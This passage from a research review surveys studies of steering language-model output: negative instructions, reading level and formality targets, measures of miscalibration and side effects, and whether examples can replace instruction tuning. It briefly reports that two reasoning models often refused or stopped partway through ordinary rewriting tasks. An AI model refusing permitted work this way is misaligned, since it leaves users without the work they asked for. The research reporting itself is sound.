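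Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) looked for such associations in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*. They had Llama-3.1-8B write short descriptions and, in some prompts, told it not to mention one of 17 concepts, including violence and self-harm. The resulting descriptions were slightly closer in meaning to the forbidden concept than descriptions written without any instruction about it, by 0.012 on a scale of similarity. Models told not to mention self-harm often wrote about crisis management and psychiatric care. The forbidden terms never appeared after a ban, but this may be because Ramnauth and Scassellati excluded outputs that broke the ban from their analyses.

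They also trained classifiers to detect each concept in the network's activations. When the prompt forbade a concept, the signal was weaker than when the prompt asked for it, but stronger than when the prompt did not mention it.

A user who wants a cheerful text may thus do better to ask for one than to list gloomy subjects to avoid. A ban on rudeness might work better than Rana's results suggest. Zhou and colleagues found that networks process "not gas" mostly by promoting related alternatives such as "solid", and less by suppressing "gas". "Not rude" has an equally obvious alternative in "polite", whereas "not Paris" has none. But a ban on rudeness has to hold for the whole text, and a hostile input creates something like high semantic pressure for a hostile reply. If Rana's curve has a counterpart for traits, such bans will fail most often after hostile inputs, when people need them most.

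Weak suppression could also help explain why Macocco and colleagues found prompting worse at removing toxicity than at adding topics. But we can't tell from the average over their ten instructions whether the prohibitions did worse than the positive requests. One could test this by putting "Be polite", "Do not be rude" or a sentence that only mentions rudeness before the same texts, and comparing how toxic the continuations are with how toxic they are when nothing is added. If "Do not be rude" raised toxicity about as much as the sentence that only mentions rudeness, priming would be the likely cause. If it lowered toxicity, but by less than "Be polite", weak suppression would be more likely.

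## Asking for a reading level or a degree of formality

A request for a second-grade text is harder to meet than a request for a simpler text, because the result can be too easy as well as too hard. To hit the level, a model must link "second grade" to features such as sentence length and word choice before it has written the text.

To hit a target Flesch–Kincaid grade, a model has to balance words per sentence against syllables per word. A text with ten words per sentence reaches grade 2 if its words average 1.16 syllables, and a text with six words per sentence reaches it at 1.29. Many other combinations work too, but a model that writes straight through can't run the formula on its own draft. If it opens with a 25-word sentence, it has to make up for this with shorter sentences or words later, without a running score.

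A model could match a requested grade level without the formula if its training data contained many texts labeled with their grade levels. The label would then be a clue about the document, like a heading. But publishers, teachers and formulas can use different standards for second-grade text, and labels such as "76% formal" probably appear before very few texts.

### Requests for a grade

Imperial and Tayyar Madabushi tested such requests in 2023 on six tuned models, including ChatGPT, Llama 2 and the much smaller FlanT5. The models continued stories from their first 50 to 70 words and simplified passages of 100 to 150 words from advanced texts. The table gives the average grades for the two models that responded most consistently, as the prompts described the level in increasing detail.

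| Model and task | No level | Grade 2 | Scale named | Scale described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, stories | 8.8 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| ChatGPT, simplifying | 9.6 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 5.2 |
| Llama 2, simplifying | 8.2 | 6.1 | 6.5 | 6.3 |

No model achieved an average between grades 1 and 3, the range that counted as success, on either task with any of the prompts. When the prompt named the grade, ChatGPT's average moved a little more than half of the way to grade 2, and Llama 2's moved about a third of the way. Adding the scale's name and a description of it changed little.

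The description may have had too little detail to help. It included the fact that the scale "looks at total words, total sentences, and total syllables in a text", but not that shorter sentences and words lower the grade. The story openings also made the request harder to follow. They came from texts at all levels from A2 to C2 on the European language scale, so a model often had to continue a demanding text in second-grade prose.

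The same models often did better when the prompt asked for level A2, but the prompt's effect is harder to judge. In the story task, BLOOMZ, a multilingual model, hit A2 in 84% of cases when the prompt named the level. LongForm-T5 rose from 54% without a level to 81% with the full description, which is clearer evidence of an effect. FlanT5, which tends to write simple text even without being asked, averaged 98% on the simplification task. ChatGPT and Dolly hit the level in at most 13% of stories, and most of their misses were at B1, one level too high. ChatGPT did much better on the simplification task.

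A year later, Aich, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Vernacular?*, asked five tuned models for answers at a first-grade Flesch–Kincaid level. They posed five questions, such as "What does the sun do?" and "What is the water cycle?", and required at least 200 words per answer. They also tried adding one or two example stories to the prompt, with grade levels of 0.97 and 1.04.

| Model | Instruction only | One example | Two examples |
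|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 5.3 | 7.6 | 6.8 |
| GPT-4 | 3.4 | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| GPT-4o | 3.2 | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.0 | 19.6 | 8.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.1 | 5.2 | 6.2 |

Aich and colleagues report that prompting and examples together lowered the reading level by 9.9 grades on average. The examples can't have caused that drop, because in nine of the ten comparisons in the table, the average reading level was higher with examples than with the instruction alone.

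The averages for Llama-3 are misleading, though. One of its answers scored grade 66.5. At 1.3 syllables per word, that score would require about 170 words per sentence, so the answer was probably a list or lacked full stops. Llama-3's median score fell from 5.9 with the instruction alone to 3.5 with one example and 3.0 with two. The examples brought its typical answer closer to first grade but also produced a few extreme outliers. With only five answers per condition, the results for the other models are also uncertain.

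Given only the instruction, GPT-4 and GPT-4o missed the formula's grade 1 but wrote about as simply as some real first-grade material. Aich and colleagues measured ten stories that a teaching website offers to first-graders and found an average grade of 2.6 and a maximum of 3.9. Both models averaged below that maximum. The questions also made low scores difficult. For example, replacing five one-syllable words with "evaporation" in a 200-word answer raises its score by 1.2 grades.

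In the same study, asking the models to answer in African-American English raised their score on a measure based on the dialect's typical vocabulary from 0.02 to 0.26. But the answers often relied on caricatured spellings such as "dey" and "fo sho", and some repeated stereotypes that were absent from the examples. A teacher wouldn't want to give such answers to a class, despite the higher score.

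### Measuring a miss in several attributes

These studies looked at one attribute at a time. A model that makes a text harder to read may also make it longer and more formal, and a reading grade doesn't measure those changes. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats each text as a point in a space with one axis per attribute. It uses four: reading difficulty, formality, length, and variety of vocabulary. Each axis runs from 0 to 1 and covers the middle 95% of about 8,300 news articles, Reddit posts, book excerpts and episode summaries. For reading difficulty, 0 is grade 2.8 and 1 is grade 12.9.

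Formality comes from a formula that uses only the percentages of different parts of speech:

F = (nouns + adjectives + prepositions + articles − pronouns − verbs − adverbs − interjections + 100) ÷ 2

"She met him there again" has only pronouns, adverbs and a verb, so the formula gives it a score of 0. "The teacher met an old friend from school" scores 87.5, because seven of its eight words count as formal. Neither sentence is slangy or stiff, so the formula measures something narrower than what most people mean by formality. But it is easy to check and stays the same across experiments. When Chang and colleagues asked a language model which of two versions was more formal, the model agreed with the formula 73% of the time, and agreement on reading difficulty was also 73%.

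Let z₀ be the position of the original text, z* the position the user wants, and ẑ the position of the model's version. The steering error is the distance between the last two, ‖z* − ẑ‖. To split it, Chang and colleagues draw a line from z₀ to z*, the direction of the request, and divide the error into a part along this line and a part at right angles to it:

miscalibration = error along the line ÷ ‖z* − z₀‖

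side effects = error at right angles to the line ÷ ‖ẑ − z₀‖

Miscalibration is thus measured as a fraction of the change the user requested, and side effects (called "orthogonality" in the paper) as a fraction of the change the model made.

Suppose a text scores 0.3 for reading difficulty and 0.4 for formality (these numbers are invented), and a user wants to raise the difficulty to 0.7 without changing the formality. The model produces a text that scores 0.6 for difficulty and 0.8 for formality.

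- The request is a change of (0.4, 0), from about grade 6 to about grade 10.
- The model's change is (0.3, 0.4), which has a length of 0.5.
- The remaining error is (0.1, −0.4), so the steering error is √(0.1² + 0.4²) = 0.41.
- Miscalibration is 0.1 ÷ 0.4 = 0.25, because the model fell short by a quarter of the requested change.
- Side effects are 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8, because most of the movement was in formality.

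This rewrite would score well on a test of reading level alone. Steering error alone is also misleading, because a model that returned the original text unchanged would have an error of 0.40, slightly lower than the rewrite's 0.41. That model would also have no side effects, so only its miscalibration of 1 would show that it had done nothing.

### What the models changed

For the main test, Chang and colleagues took 64 texts and set 32 goals for each, for a total of 2,048 requests. Every goal changed three of the attributes by between 0.1 and 0.7 and left the fourth unchanged. They chose the texts and goals to cover the space evenly, because ordinary collections of prompts contain many requests for longer and more formal text but few for shorter and more formal text. The prompts described the size of each change in words instead of numbers. "Slightly" meant a change below 0.2, about two grades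 of reading difficulty, and "much" meant a change above 0.5, about five grades. The scoring sorted goals and results into the same coarse bands, so that a model wouldn't lose points for interpreting "slightly" a little differently.

All the models were tuned, and they included the GPT series from 3.5 to 4.1, Llama 3 to 3.3, Qwen3 and distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1. Median steering error was 0.43 for GPT-4.1 and 0.45 for Llama-3.3-70B, while choosing levels at random would have given 0.77. Larger models were better at changing a text by the right amount, with median miscalibration of 0.67 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.46 for the 70-billion-parameter version. Side effects hardly decreased with size, and the lowest median in the Llama family was 0.72, for Llama-3.3-70B.

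The side-effect score is the sine of the angle between the requested change and the actual one. A score of 0.72 corresponds to an angle of 46 degrees, so at least half of that model's rewrites deviated from the requested direction by about that much or more. But the score measures more than side effects. If a user asks for a text that is much longer and much more formal, and the model makes it much longer but only slightly more formal, the score rises even though no other attribute has changed. With three requested changes per prompt, some of the high scores must come from this kind of imbalance. The score also ignores the size of the change, so a tiny change in the wrong direction scores the same as a large one.

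The clearest evidence of true side effects comes from requests that mentioned reading difficulty but not formality. When Llama-3.3-70B made texts harder to read, it also made them more formal. Prompts that went against this tendency, such as those asking for text that was harder to read and less formal, had a higher median steering error (0.54) than prompts that asked for both attributes to move in the same direction (0.40). The largest GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models tested showed the same pattern.

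This link doesn't follow from the formulas themselves, because one uses syllables and sentence length and the other uses parts of speech. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B was asked to make a Reddit post more formal and easier to read. The post began by saying that the writer knew X from high school, which the model changed to "The individual in question, who shall be referred to as X". The rewrite used fewer pronouns and more nouns, as formality required, but the average word grew from 1.1 to 1.7 syllables, which alone adds about seven grades. After further training for this task, the model's words averaged 1.4 syllables, still longer than in the original, but it cut the average sentence from 22.5 words to 12.5. By the Flesch–Kincaid formula, the shorter sentences more than offset the longer words.

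Formal writing is usually harder to read, so a model that learned from ordinary text would tend to change formality and reading difficulty together. Chang and colleagues looked for a further cause in an analysis they call preliminary. They compared the correlations between attributes in the original texts with those in the part of the rewrites that neither the original nor the request explained. Many of the correlations changed sign, which suggests that the model introduces some of its own.

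### Better prompts and more attempts

The prompt used for these figures named the changes to make and included the prohibition "You MUST not change anything else about the other parts of the text". Chang and colleagues compared this prompt with several alternatives on Llama-3.1-8B. In one, they dropped the prohibition. In another, they told the model to propose specific edits before writing. In others, they gave the model such edits as instructions, such as combining short sentences or using fewer contractions.

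Dropping the prohibition and adding the instructions lowered median miscalibration from 0.67 to 0.44, about the level the 70-billion-parameter version had reached with the original prompt. The instructions probably helped because they name features the model can act on as it writes, which "more formal" doesn't. The prohibition may have done harm by discouraging changes in general, since almost any edit to reading difficulty alters something else. Some prompts, including ones with the prohibition, reduced side effects a little, but side effects stayed close to the maximum. Stating the request on a scale from 1 to 10 also helped only slightly.

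To test whether the model could write better versions at all, the researchers had it write several and kept the one with the lowest steering error. The best of four attempts by Llama-3.1-8B had a median error of 0.40, lower than GPT-4.1's 0.43 on a single attempt. The model could therefore write good versions but was unlikely to do so on any one attempt. Each doubling of the number of attempts, up to 128, lowered the median by at most 0.03. This method also requires a formula to score every attempt, and many attributes don't have one.

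They then trained Llama-3.1-8B with reinforcement learning, using the steering error as a penalty. To keep this manageable, they limited the attributes to reading difficulty and formality and asked for a change in only one of them. Before this training, average miscalibration on the simpler task was 0.99, about what the model would have scored by returning every text unchanged. It did return 13% of them unchanged. Training reduced miscalibration to 0.29 and the steering error from 0.30 to 0.12, and the copying stopped. Side effects rose from 0.15 to 0.16, partly because copying had kept them low.

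Chang and colleagues also report that training nearly closed the gap in side effects between requests to change two attributes in the same direction and requests to change them in opposite directions. The gap narrowed mostly because average side effects rose from 0.22 to 0.32 for the easier, same-direction requests, while those for opposite changes fell only from 0.33 to 0.32. This is weak evidence that the model learned to control the two attributes separately.

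### Which levels a prompt can reach

A model might miss a requested level because no prompt of that kind can produce it, or because producing it takes a different prompt from the one the user would expect. *GenCtrl* (January 2026), by researchers at Apple and two universities, separates these cases using ideas from control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and other systems.

The reachable set contains every level that some permitted sequence of user requests can produce after a given opening message. The controllable set contains the levels reachable from every opening, though in practice the researchers relaxed this to at least 90% of openings. If a model can write both very formal and very informal text after "Hello!" but only formal text after most other openings, the informal levels are outside the controllable set.

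A model can be controllable without taking requests literally. Suppose it writes at a formality of 0.9 when the user asks for 0.1, and at 0.1 when the user asks for 0.9. It could still be fully controllable, since every level might be reachable, but users would get the opposite of what they asked for. *GenCtrl* therefore also measures calibration, using the average distance between requested and output levels and the correlation between them.

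Nobody can try every possible input, so the method estimates the reachable set from random requests. It divides the scale into N bins and ignores any bin that a random request hits with a probability below p. The chance that m conversations all miss one particular bin is then at most (1 − p)^m. The chance that they miss at least one of the N bins is at most N(1 − p)^m. To keep this below a chosen error rate δ, the experimenter needs

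m ≥ ln(δ ÷ N) ÷ ln(1 − p)

and at least as many conversations as bins. With ten bins and both p and δ at 0.05, the formula gives ln(0.005) ÷ ln(0.95) = 103.3, so 104 conversations are enough. In a check with Gemma3-4B, about 40 would have done. The bound is cautious because it makes no assumptions about how the model works.

Estimating the controllable set takes many more conversations, because a mistake about any one opening can make the result wrong. By the paper's second bound, about 200 conversations from each of 64 openings would be enough for 95% confidence overall, which is nearly 13,000 conversations in all. The guarantee covers only the chosen scorer and the chosen kinds of opening and request, and would not extend to a differently worded prompt.

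### The formality test

The researchers applied this to three tuned models: SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B. A simulated user asked for a short story at a random level of formality, and a neural network scored the formality of the answer. After each miss, the user told the model whether the story was too formal or not formal enough and gave the requested and actual scores, for up to five turns. In half the conditions, the first prompt also contained five examples, at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% formality.

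Without examples, the controllable set grew over the turns, but no model covered the whole scale by the fifth turn. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B became fully controllable, but SmolLM3-3B did not. Examples helped Qwen and Gemma more than feedback did, since one turn with examples covered more of the scale than five turns without them. Feedback helped SmolLM3 more than examples did.

Increasing model size helped less than adding examples. The researchers also tested Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters without examples. Control and calibration improved most between the smallest sizes, and calibration then levelled off. Even the 14-billion-parameter model missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, while random output would miss by 0.33. Its outputs did become more formal as the requested formality rose, but its average error was no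 better than if it had written everything at medium formality (0.5). With five examples and feedback, the much smaller Qwen3-4B had a typical error of 0.09.

The examples may have helped so much because they showed the model what the scorer's numbers mean. It would be hard to guess that the scorer rates "She bought the book, then she went to the beach" as 75% formal. In three published conversations, Qwen3-4B started from the example nearest to the requested level and changed a few words. When the user asked for 25.65%, it changed the 25% example, "Wow I'm so tired", to say it was "so tired of this weather", which scored 12.27%. After the feedback, it wrote "i'm really fed up with the rain today", which scored 25.24%.

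Exact feedback often failed to bring the models closer to the target. They tended to overshoot it, most visibly Qwen and Gemma with five examples. A person using the same scores would probably have trouble too, because a small edit can change the score sharply. In another of the printed conversations, changing "boarded the train" to "took a seat on the train" between the first and second answers, along with one other small change, raised the score from 64% to 76%. If the scorer measures confidence that a text is formal, as toxicity classifiers measure confidence that a text is toxic, medium scores may just mark texts it can't classify confidently, and asking for 50% would mean asking for an ambiguous text.

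Feedback can also lead a model to repeat itself while trying to fix an error that hardly matters. Asked for 96.31%, Qwen wrote a text that scored 99.72%, then four versions of a sentence that began "Kindly proceed to the designated location". All four scored above 99%, and the last was identical to the first. The miss was about three percentage points, well within the ten-point tolerance the researchers used to estimate the reachable set.

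The models had similar trouble with attributes that don't depend on a neural scorer. One task asked for a sentence with a given average word length, between two and ten letters, which is close to one of the two components of reading level. Even with five examples, the controllable set covered only 61% of the range for Gemma3-4B, 18% for SmolLM3-3B and 7% for Qwen3-4B, which had been the best at formality. Qwen often gave stock sentences such as the one about the quick brown fox. Part of this range is unreasonable, since English sentences rarely average nine or ten letters per word, and the models did worst on the longer lengths. When asked for strings of one to ten characters, Gemma covered 80% of the range.

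### Base models and newer models

None of these four studies tested a base model. In their training experiment, Chang and colleagues call Llama-3.1-8B the base model, but it is the instruction-tuned version before the extra training. The results therefore can't show how much of the difficulty with levels comes from instruction tuning. The plain-prefix results on diffusion models don't settle this either, because those models may also have been tuned.

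If base models treat a prompt as the start of a document, they should follow some labels better than others. "Grade 2 reading worksheet" is a plausible heading for a simple text, so a base model might write one, perhaps with comprehension questions. "Generate a story that is 76% formal" is unlikely to head any document. Five scored examples would give a base model a pattern to continue, and the test in *GenCtrl* would be easy to repeat on the base versions of Qwen3 and Gemma3. The experimenter would have to cut off any further examples the model adds after the story.

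The models in these studies are also getting old. The newest, such as GPT-4.1 and Qwen3, date from 2025, and calibration improved with size in both of the larger studies. A model that drafts a text, counts its words and syllables, and revises it before answering could avoid the problem of not knowing the text's score while writing. Chang and colleagues tested two OpenAI models that reason before answering, o1-mini and o3-mini, but left them out of the main comparison because they often refused or stopped partway through. Both models also had severe side effects.

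## What instruction tuning adds, what it costs, and how far examples can replace it

Even tuned models often miss a requested level, but they respond to plain requests much more than base models do. Tuning might teach a model to follow instructions, or it might bring out an ability the base model already has. The second view is called the superficial alignment hypothesis. The 2023 paper "LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" proposed it, based on a base model that became a good assistant after tuning on only about 1,000 examples. The paper concluded that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in base training, and that tuning mainly teaches it which format to use with people. If so, a good enough prompt might bring out the same ability without tuning.

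"Knowledge", "abilities" and "format" are vague terms, so people have read similar results as evidence for and against the hypothesis. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace them with a length. For a task T and a model with weights θ, they define

C(T at score δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that reaches score δ on T when it can use the model

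The program can contain a prompt, changed weights, or training examples and the code to train on them, so all three can be compared by program length. Under the hypothesis, many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one once a base model is available. Nobody can compute the shortest length, but the length of any working program is an upper limit on it.

The base models SmolLM3 and Olmo3 were tested on mathematics, translation and instruction following. Programs as small as 151 kilobytes were enough for strong results on some of these tasks, but getting the best performance took megabytes or gigabytes. After tuning, programs several orders of magnitude shorter reached the same scores. On this account, tuning shortens the program needed to call up an ability the model already has. "Please complete the text politely" is only 33 bytes long, so it could fail on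 a base model that would write politely after a longer prompt.

Measurements inside the network partly support the hypothesis. *Represented but misread* (2026) found that, from the middle layers onward, tuning mostly changed what happens at the tokens after a text, where the model prepares its answer, rather than at the text's own tokens. But in some models, including Gemma 3, tuning also reduced the information available at the answer position, so it did not leave everything else intact.

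### Following instructions without training on them

Base models trained only on responses, with the instructions left blank, won about 43% of comparisons with instruction-tuned versions. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* rules out two simple explanations. Some training responses begin by restating the request, which could show a model how requests and responses belong together. But after GPT-4 rewrote the 99 such responses it found among the 1,030, OLMo's win rate stayed at about 43%. The tags for the user's and the assistant's turns could also have suggested a conversation, but Llama-2-7B still won 41.8% of the time when the tags were replaced with the meaningless labels A and B.

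The researchers then trained the base models on requests and responses from a single narrow task. The table shows how often a model judge preferred each narrowly trained model to the same base model tuned on LIMA when both answered general requests.

| Training data | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| 374 requests for Python code | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| 1,000 school maths problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
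| 571 poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| 1,000 recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| 1,000 chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

A model fine-tuned only on poems, for instance, could explain in prose how the US states got their names. The models fine-tuned on chess were the exception, answering almost everything with a chess game. The researchers suspect this happened because nearly all games open with one of a few moves, which makes the beginning very easy to learn.

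The narrow training affected the style of other answers only slightly. The maths-trained model used the maths style when a request resembled a maths problem, but otherwise wrote ordinary answers. Many of these still ended with four hash signs and a number, as its training answers had. An attribute trained into a base model with narrow examples may therefore carry over only weakly to other requests. For example, a company that trained a base model on courteous replies to complaints might get a general assistant that is especially courteous only when it answers complaints.

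Finally, the researchers left the weights alone and multiplied the base model's predictions by those of a tiny hand-written model:

p(w | x) = p_base(w | x) · p_rules(w | x) ÷ Z(x)

Here w is a possible next token, x is the text so far, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The hand-written model gives each token a score and applies the softmax. A score of s therefore multiplies a token's odds by e^s, compared with a token that scores zero. There are three rules:

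- The token that ends the text scores 15 × (length of the response ÷ 250). After 50 tokens, this makes ending 20 times as likely relative to other tokens, and after 100 tokens about 400 times.
- Fifteen tokens have fixed scores. "I" scores −5, which divides its odds by about 150, and "should" scores −6. The angle bracket used in the turn tags scores −4. Exclamation marks, line breaks and list symbols score +1.
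- Every token that the response already contains scores −1.5, which divides its odds by about 4.5.

With these rules, Llama-2-7B's win rate rose from 2.4% to 24.4%. It was 10.4% without the first rule, 16.3% without the second and 14.3% without the third. None of the rules depends on the instruction, so the link between request and answer must come from the base model. The unmodified model's low win rate must be partly due to faults such as failing to stop and repeating itself.

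The experiment's rules closed less than half of the gap to equal quality, and nobody knows what would close the rest. The researchers adjusted the scores by hand on 56 other requests, so the rules partly reflect their own idea of a good answer. They did not show that training on poems or recipes changes a model in a similar way.

They also didn't test attribute instructions. A fixed bonus for exclamation marks makes every answer livelier, whether or not the user wants that. Rules of this kind can't make a text polite only when the user asks. That requires the base model itself to respond to the word "polite", and GPT-3 showed no visible response to OpenAI's instruction to be respectful.

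A model can also learn to follow instructions from text that contains none. Xie, Syu and Lee (2024), in *Non-instructional Fine-tuning*, cut 80,000 web texts in two and had a tuned GPT-4 model write new second halves. They trained Mistral-7B on the result and tested it on MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with follow-ups that GPT-4 marks from 1 to 10. The score rose from 3.73 to 7.29, above the 6.84 of the official tuned version. Training on the original web texts instead gave 3.57, so the gain came from something in how the tuned model writes. GPT-4 may give higher marks to text that resembles its own, but training on 10,000 continuations by Claude 3 models also raised the score, to between 6.45 and 6.87.

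### Whether tuned models use the meaning of an instruction

If so little training is enough, tuned models may have learned what an answer should look like without learning to read instructions closely. Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, tested this with a small model, T5, and a collection of more than 800 tasks, each with a written definition. They cut the definitions of classification tasks to the list of allowed labels and removed the definitions of writing tasks entirely. Models trained and tested this way did almost as well on new tasks as models that had the full definitions. Training on examples with wrong answers also did almost no harm when each task had at most 50 training items.

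On the classification tasks, much of the improvement came from learning the format. With one training item per task, the share of answers that were allowed labels rose from 27% to 97%, and accuracy rose from 13% to 43%, about the same as choosing an allowed label at random (42.6%). With 200 items per task, accuracy reached 52%, so the models had learned more than the format.

This criticism applies less to attribute instructions. A list of labels such as "positive" and "negative" reveals most of a classification task, but a request for polite text has no such list. Kung and Peng also tested Alpaca, a seven-billion-parameter model tuned on 52,000 varied instructions. Removing the definitions lowered its score on writing tasks from 44.4 to 34.8, while cutting them to a list of labels lowered its classification score only from 45.1 to 41.7. InstructGPT provides clearer evidence, because the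 respectful and offensive instructions both led to a completed sentence, but the respectful one lowered toxicity and the offensive one raised it. The wording clearly mattered, although the model may have used only the associations of words such as "polite" and "offensive".

### How far examples close the gap

A user who can't tune a base model can put worked examples in the prompt instead. In the best-known attempt, *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) first compared the token choices of Llama-2-7B and its tuned version. They had the tuned model answer 1,000 requests, always choosing its most probable token, and checked how the base model ranked each token given the same preceding text. The base model ranked the token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens it ranked lower were mostly stylistic, such as "However", "Thank"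 and "sorry", and the two models differed most at the start of an answer.

These figures make the models look more alike than their outputs are. The base model was always given the tuned model's text so far, so it never had to produce the right opening itself. If it had a 77.7% chance of matching the tuned model at each token, independently of the others, it would match all of the first 20 tokens less than 1% of the time. Attribute instructions are also meant to change style, and words like "thank" and "sorry" do a lot to make a reply polite even though they add no facts. The few tokens that tuning changes may therefore be the important ones for a user who cares about manner.

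Lin and colleagues then wrote URIAL, a fixed 1,011-token prompt for base models. It describes a helpful, polite and honest assistant and gives three requests with answers. The requests are about renewable energy, questioning a suspect, and how to torture a friend who stole money. The answers are friendly and well organised, and the last comforts the user and suggests better ideas.

GPT models rated the results from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including safety and how engaging the text was. With a simple template and no examples, base Llama-2-7B averaged 2.90. Plainly written examples raised the average to 3.18, and URIAL raised it to 4.33, close to the tuned version's 4.47. The engagement rating was 3.23 with the plain examples and 4.65 with URIAL, so a base model can pick up a style very well from examples. On Mistral-7B, URIAL scored higher than the official tuned version, 4.63 to 4.44.

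Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) later got less favourable results in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, which ran URIAL on more models and scored them on MT-Bench.

| Model | Base with URIAL | Official tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B (v0.1) | 6.67 | 6.85 |
| Llama-2-70B | 7.11 | 7.20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.13 | 8.00 |
| Llama-3-70B | 6.40 | 8.74 |
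| GPT-4 | 6.50 | 8.99 |

URIAL nearly matched tuning on the first two models, which were also in the original study, but not on the others. Much of the gap comes from follow-up questions. Base GPT-4 scored 7.96 on first questions and 5.04 on follow-ups, while the tuned version scored about 9 on both. URIAL's examples contain no follow-ups, and adding some raised Llama-3.1-8B's follow-up score from 5.31 to 6.44.

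URIAL's success also came partly from how the software chose tokens. Base Mistral-7B (v0.2) scored 6.61 on first questions without any examples when the software always took the most probable token, with a penalty on repetition, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. This is consistent with the hand-written rules, one of which also penalised repetition.

Zhao and colleagues tested what each part of the examples contributes. Llama-3.1-8B scored 6.25 on first questions with no examples and 6.95 with all three. It scored 6.83 with the answers alone, so it hardly needed to see which question each answer belonged to, just as base models learned well from responses without instructions. With the questions alone it scored 4.48, worse than with no examples. One would expect this if a base model reads the prompt as the beginning of a document, because a page of unanswered questions probably continues with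 more questions. The model scored lowest, 3.73, with answers taken from a different kind of task.

Adding more examples helped up to about 30, then scores levelled off. Choosing them carefully worked better. The researchers tried 100 candidates as a fourth example, then looked for a fifth and a sixth only among those that had scored well. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's score to 7.61 with four examples and 7.81 with six, compared with 8.27 for the tuned version. However, they had picked the examples for their effect on this same benchmark, and the gains on a second benchmark were less consistent. Prompting still used data more efficiently than fine-tuning, which needed at least 2,000 examples of the same kind to match what 20 or 30 achieved in Llama-3.1-8B's prompt.

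Ponce and Etchegoyhen (2025), in *In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning*, repeated the comparison on newer and smaller models. The table gives average ratings for answers in English on a scale of 1 to 5, excluding the safety rating.

| Model | Plain prompt | URIAL | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.45 | 3.85 | 4.62 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.99 | 2.70 | 4.20 |
| EuroLLM-9B | 3.78 | 4.27 | 4.29 |
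| EuroLLM-1.7B | 1.68 | 2.96 | 3.28 |

URIAL fell far short of tuning in the Llama models but came close in the EuroLLM models. The researchers suggest that one reason is that the tuned Llama models were also trained on human preferences, while the tuned EuroLLM models were not. Examples may replace training on instructions and responses better than they replace preference training, although the two families differ in other ways too.

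Manner was again easier to copy than substance. EuroLLM-9B scored higher for engagement with URIAL (4.20) than with tuning (3.90). In the two larger models, URIAL raised the average safety rating from 2.01 to 4.88, compared with 4.96 for tuning. Helpfulness and depth lagged further behind tuning in Llama. Small base models also remained unreliable. Even with URIAL, 13.4% of Llama-3.2-1B's outputs never ended or contained unrequested code.

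*Prompt-Robust Language Models* (2026) agrees with this on tasks with known answers. It gave base models four correctly answered examples from the test tasks, but the best training method, which had no examples from those tasks, did better on every model and every measure.

### What tuning costs

In all these tests, the examples show a base model how to do something that a tuned model does when asked. Examples can also contain information that no model could have beforehand, such as how a particular person answers survey questions. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) calls the ability to adapt to such information in-context steerability, and finds that tuning often damages it.

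They assembled more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources. Some ask the model to predict one person's opinions or ratings. Others ask for another text from a varied collection, or another number from a random process. Each prompt describes the task and gives some examples, and the model has to predict the next output. Besides accuracy, the researchers measured the loss:

loss = −log p(actual output | description, examples so far)

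A low loss means the model gave the actual output a high probability. The comparison covers the base and tuned versions of Gemma-3-12B, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B, with both measures averaged over different numbers of examples. The tuned models used whichever of three prompt formats worked best for them, one plain and two in chat style, so an unsuitable format is unlikely to explain their results.

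Tuning lowered accuracy significantly in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in only seven. Two of those seven involved predicting which chatbot replies a person would prefer, which is close to what tuned models train for. On free-text tasks, the loss was higher after tuning in 117 of 144 comparisons and lower in two. But on eight ordinary tests of ability in the same format, tuning raised accuracy in eight of 24 comparisons and lowered it in two, so tuned models can still use examples when a task has one right answer.

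The size of the damage depends on the measure. In one task, the models saw up to 21 of a person's answers to a survey about values and predicted the next one. Tuning barely changed Gemma's accuracy, which fell from 42.1% to 40.4%, but it raised the loss from 1.50 to 4.10. This means that the typical probability the model gave to the person's actual answer fell from about 22% to under 2%, because the tuned model was far too sure of its guesses. The averages also don't separate a poor first guess from slow learning from examples, so a tuned model could have a higher loss even if each new example helped it as much as it helped the base model.

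Another experiment measured the variety of the models' outputs by collecting 100 outputs for each of 22 tasks with many correct answers. When the prompt contained only a description, more than 70% of the tuned models' outputs were valid, compared with less than 20% for the base models. But tuned Gemma and Qwen produced only five or six different valid answers per task. When the prompt also contained three examples, the base models produced more different valid answers than the tuned ones.

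The proposed remedy, also named Spectrum Tuning, trains a base model on sequences that each contain a task description and many outputs of that task in random order. Training counts only errors in predicting the outputs. The model has to predict the first output from the description alone, which rewards it for spreading its probability over everything that would fit. It can predict later outputs better by learning from the earlier ones. A fifth of the sequences omit the description, so the model has to infer the task from the examples.

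They trained each base model for one pass over about 39,000 sequences and tested it on tasks from other sources. On multiple-choice tasks, the loss was lower than the base model's in 14 of 15 comparisons, while accuracy was mostly unchanged. Given only a description, the models produced valid outputs more than 60% of the time, with between 32 and 41 different valid answers per task. The method thus kept the base models' variety and added much of the tuned models' ability to respond to a description. However, the models often ignored requirements such as "In five words", and a request for a reading level is a similar requirement.

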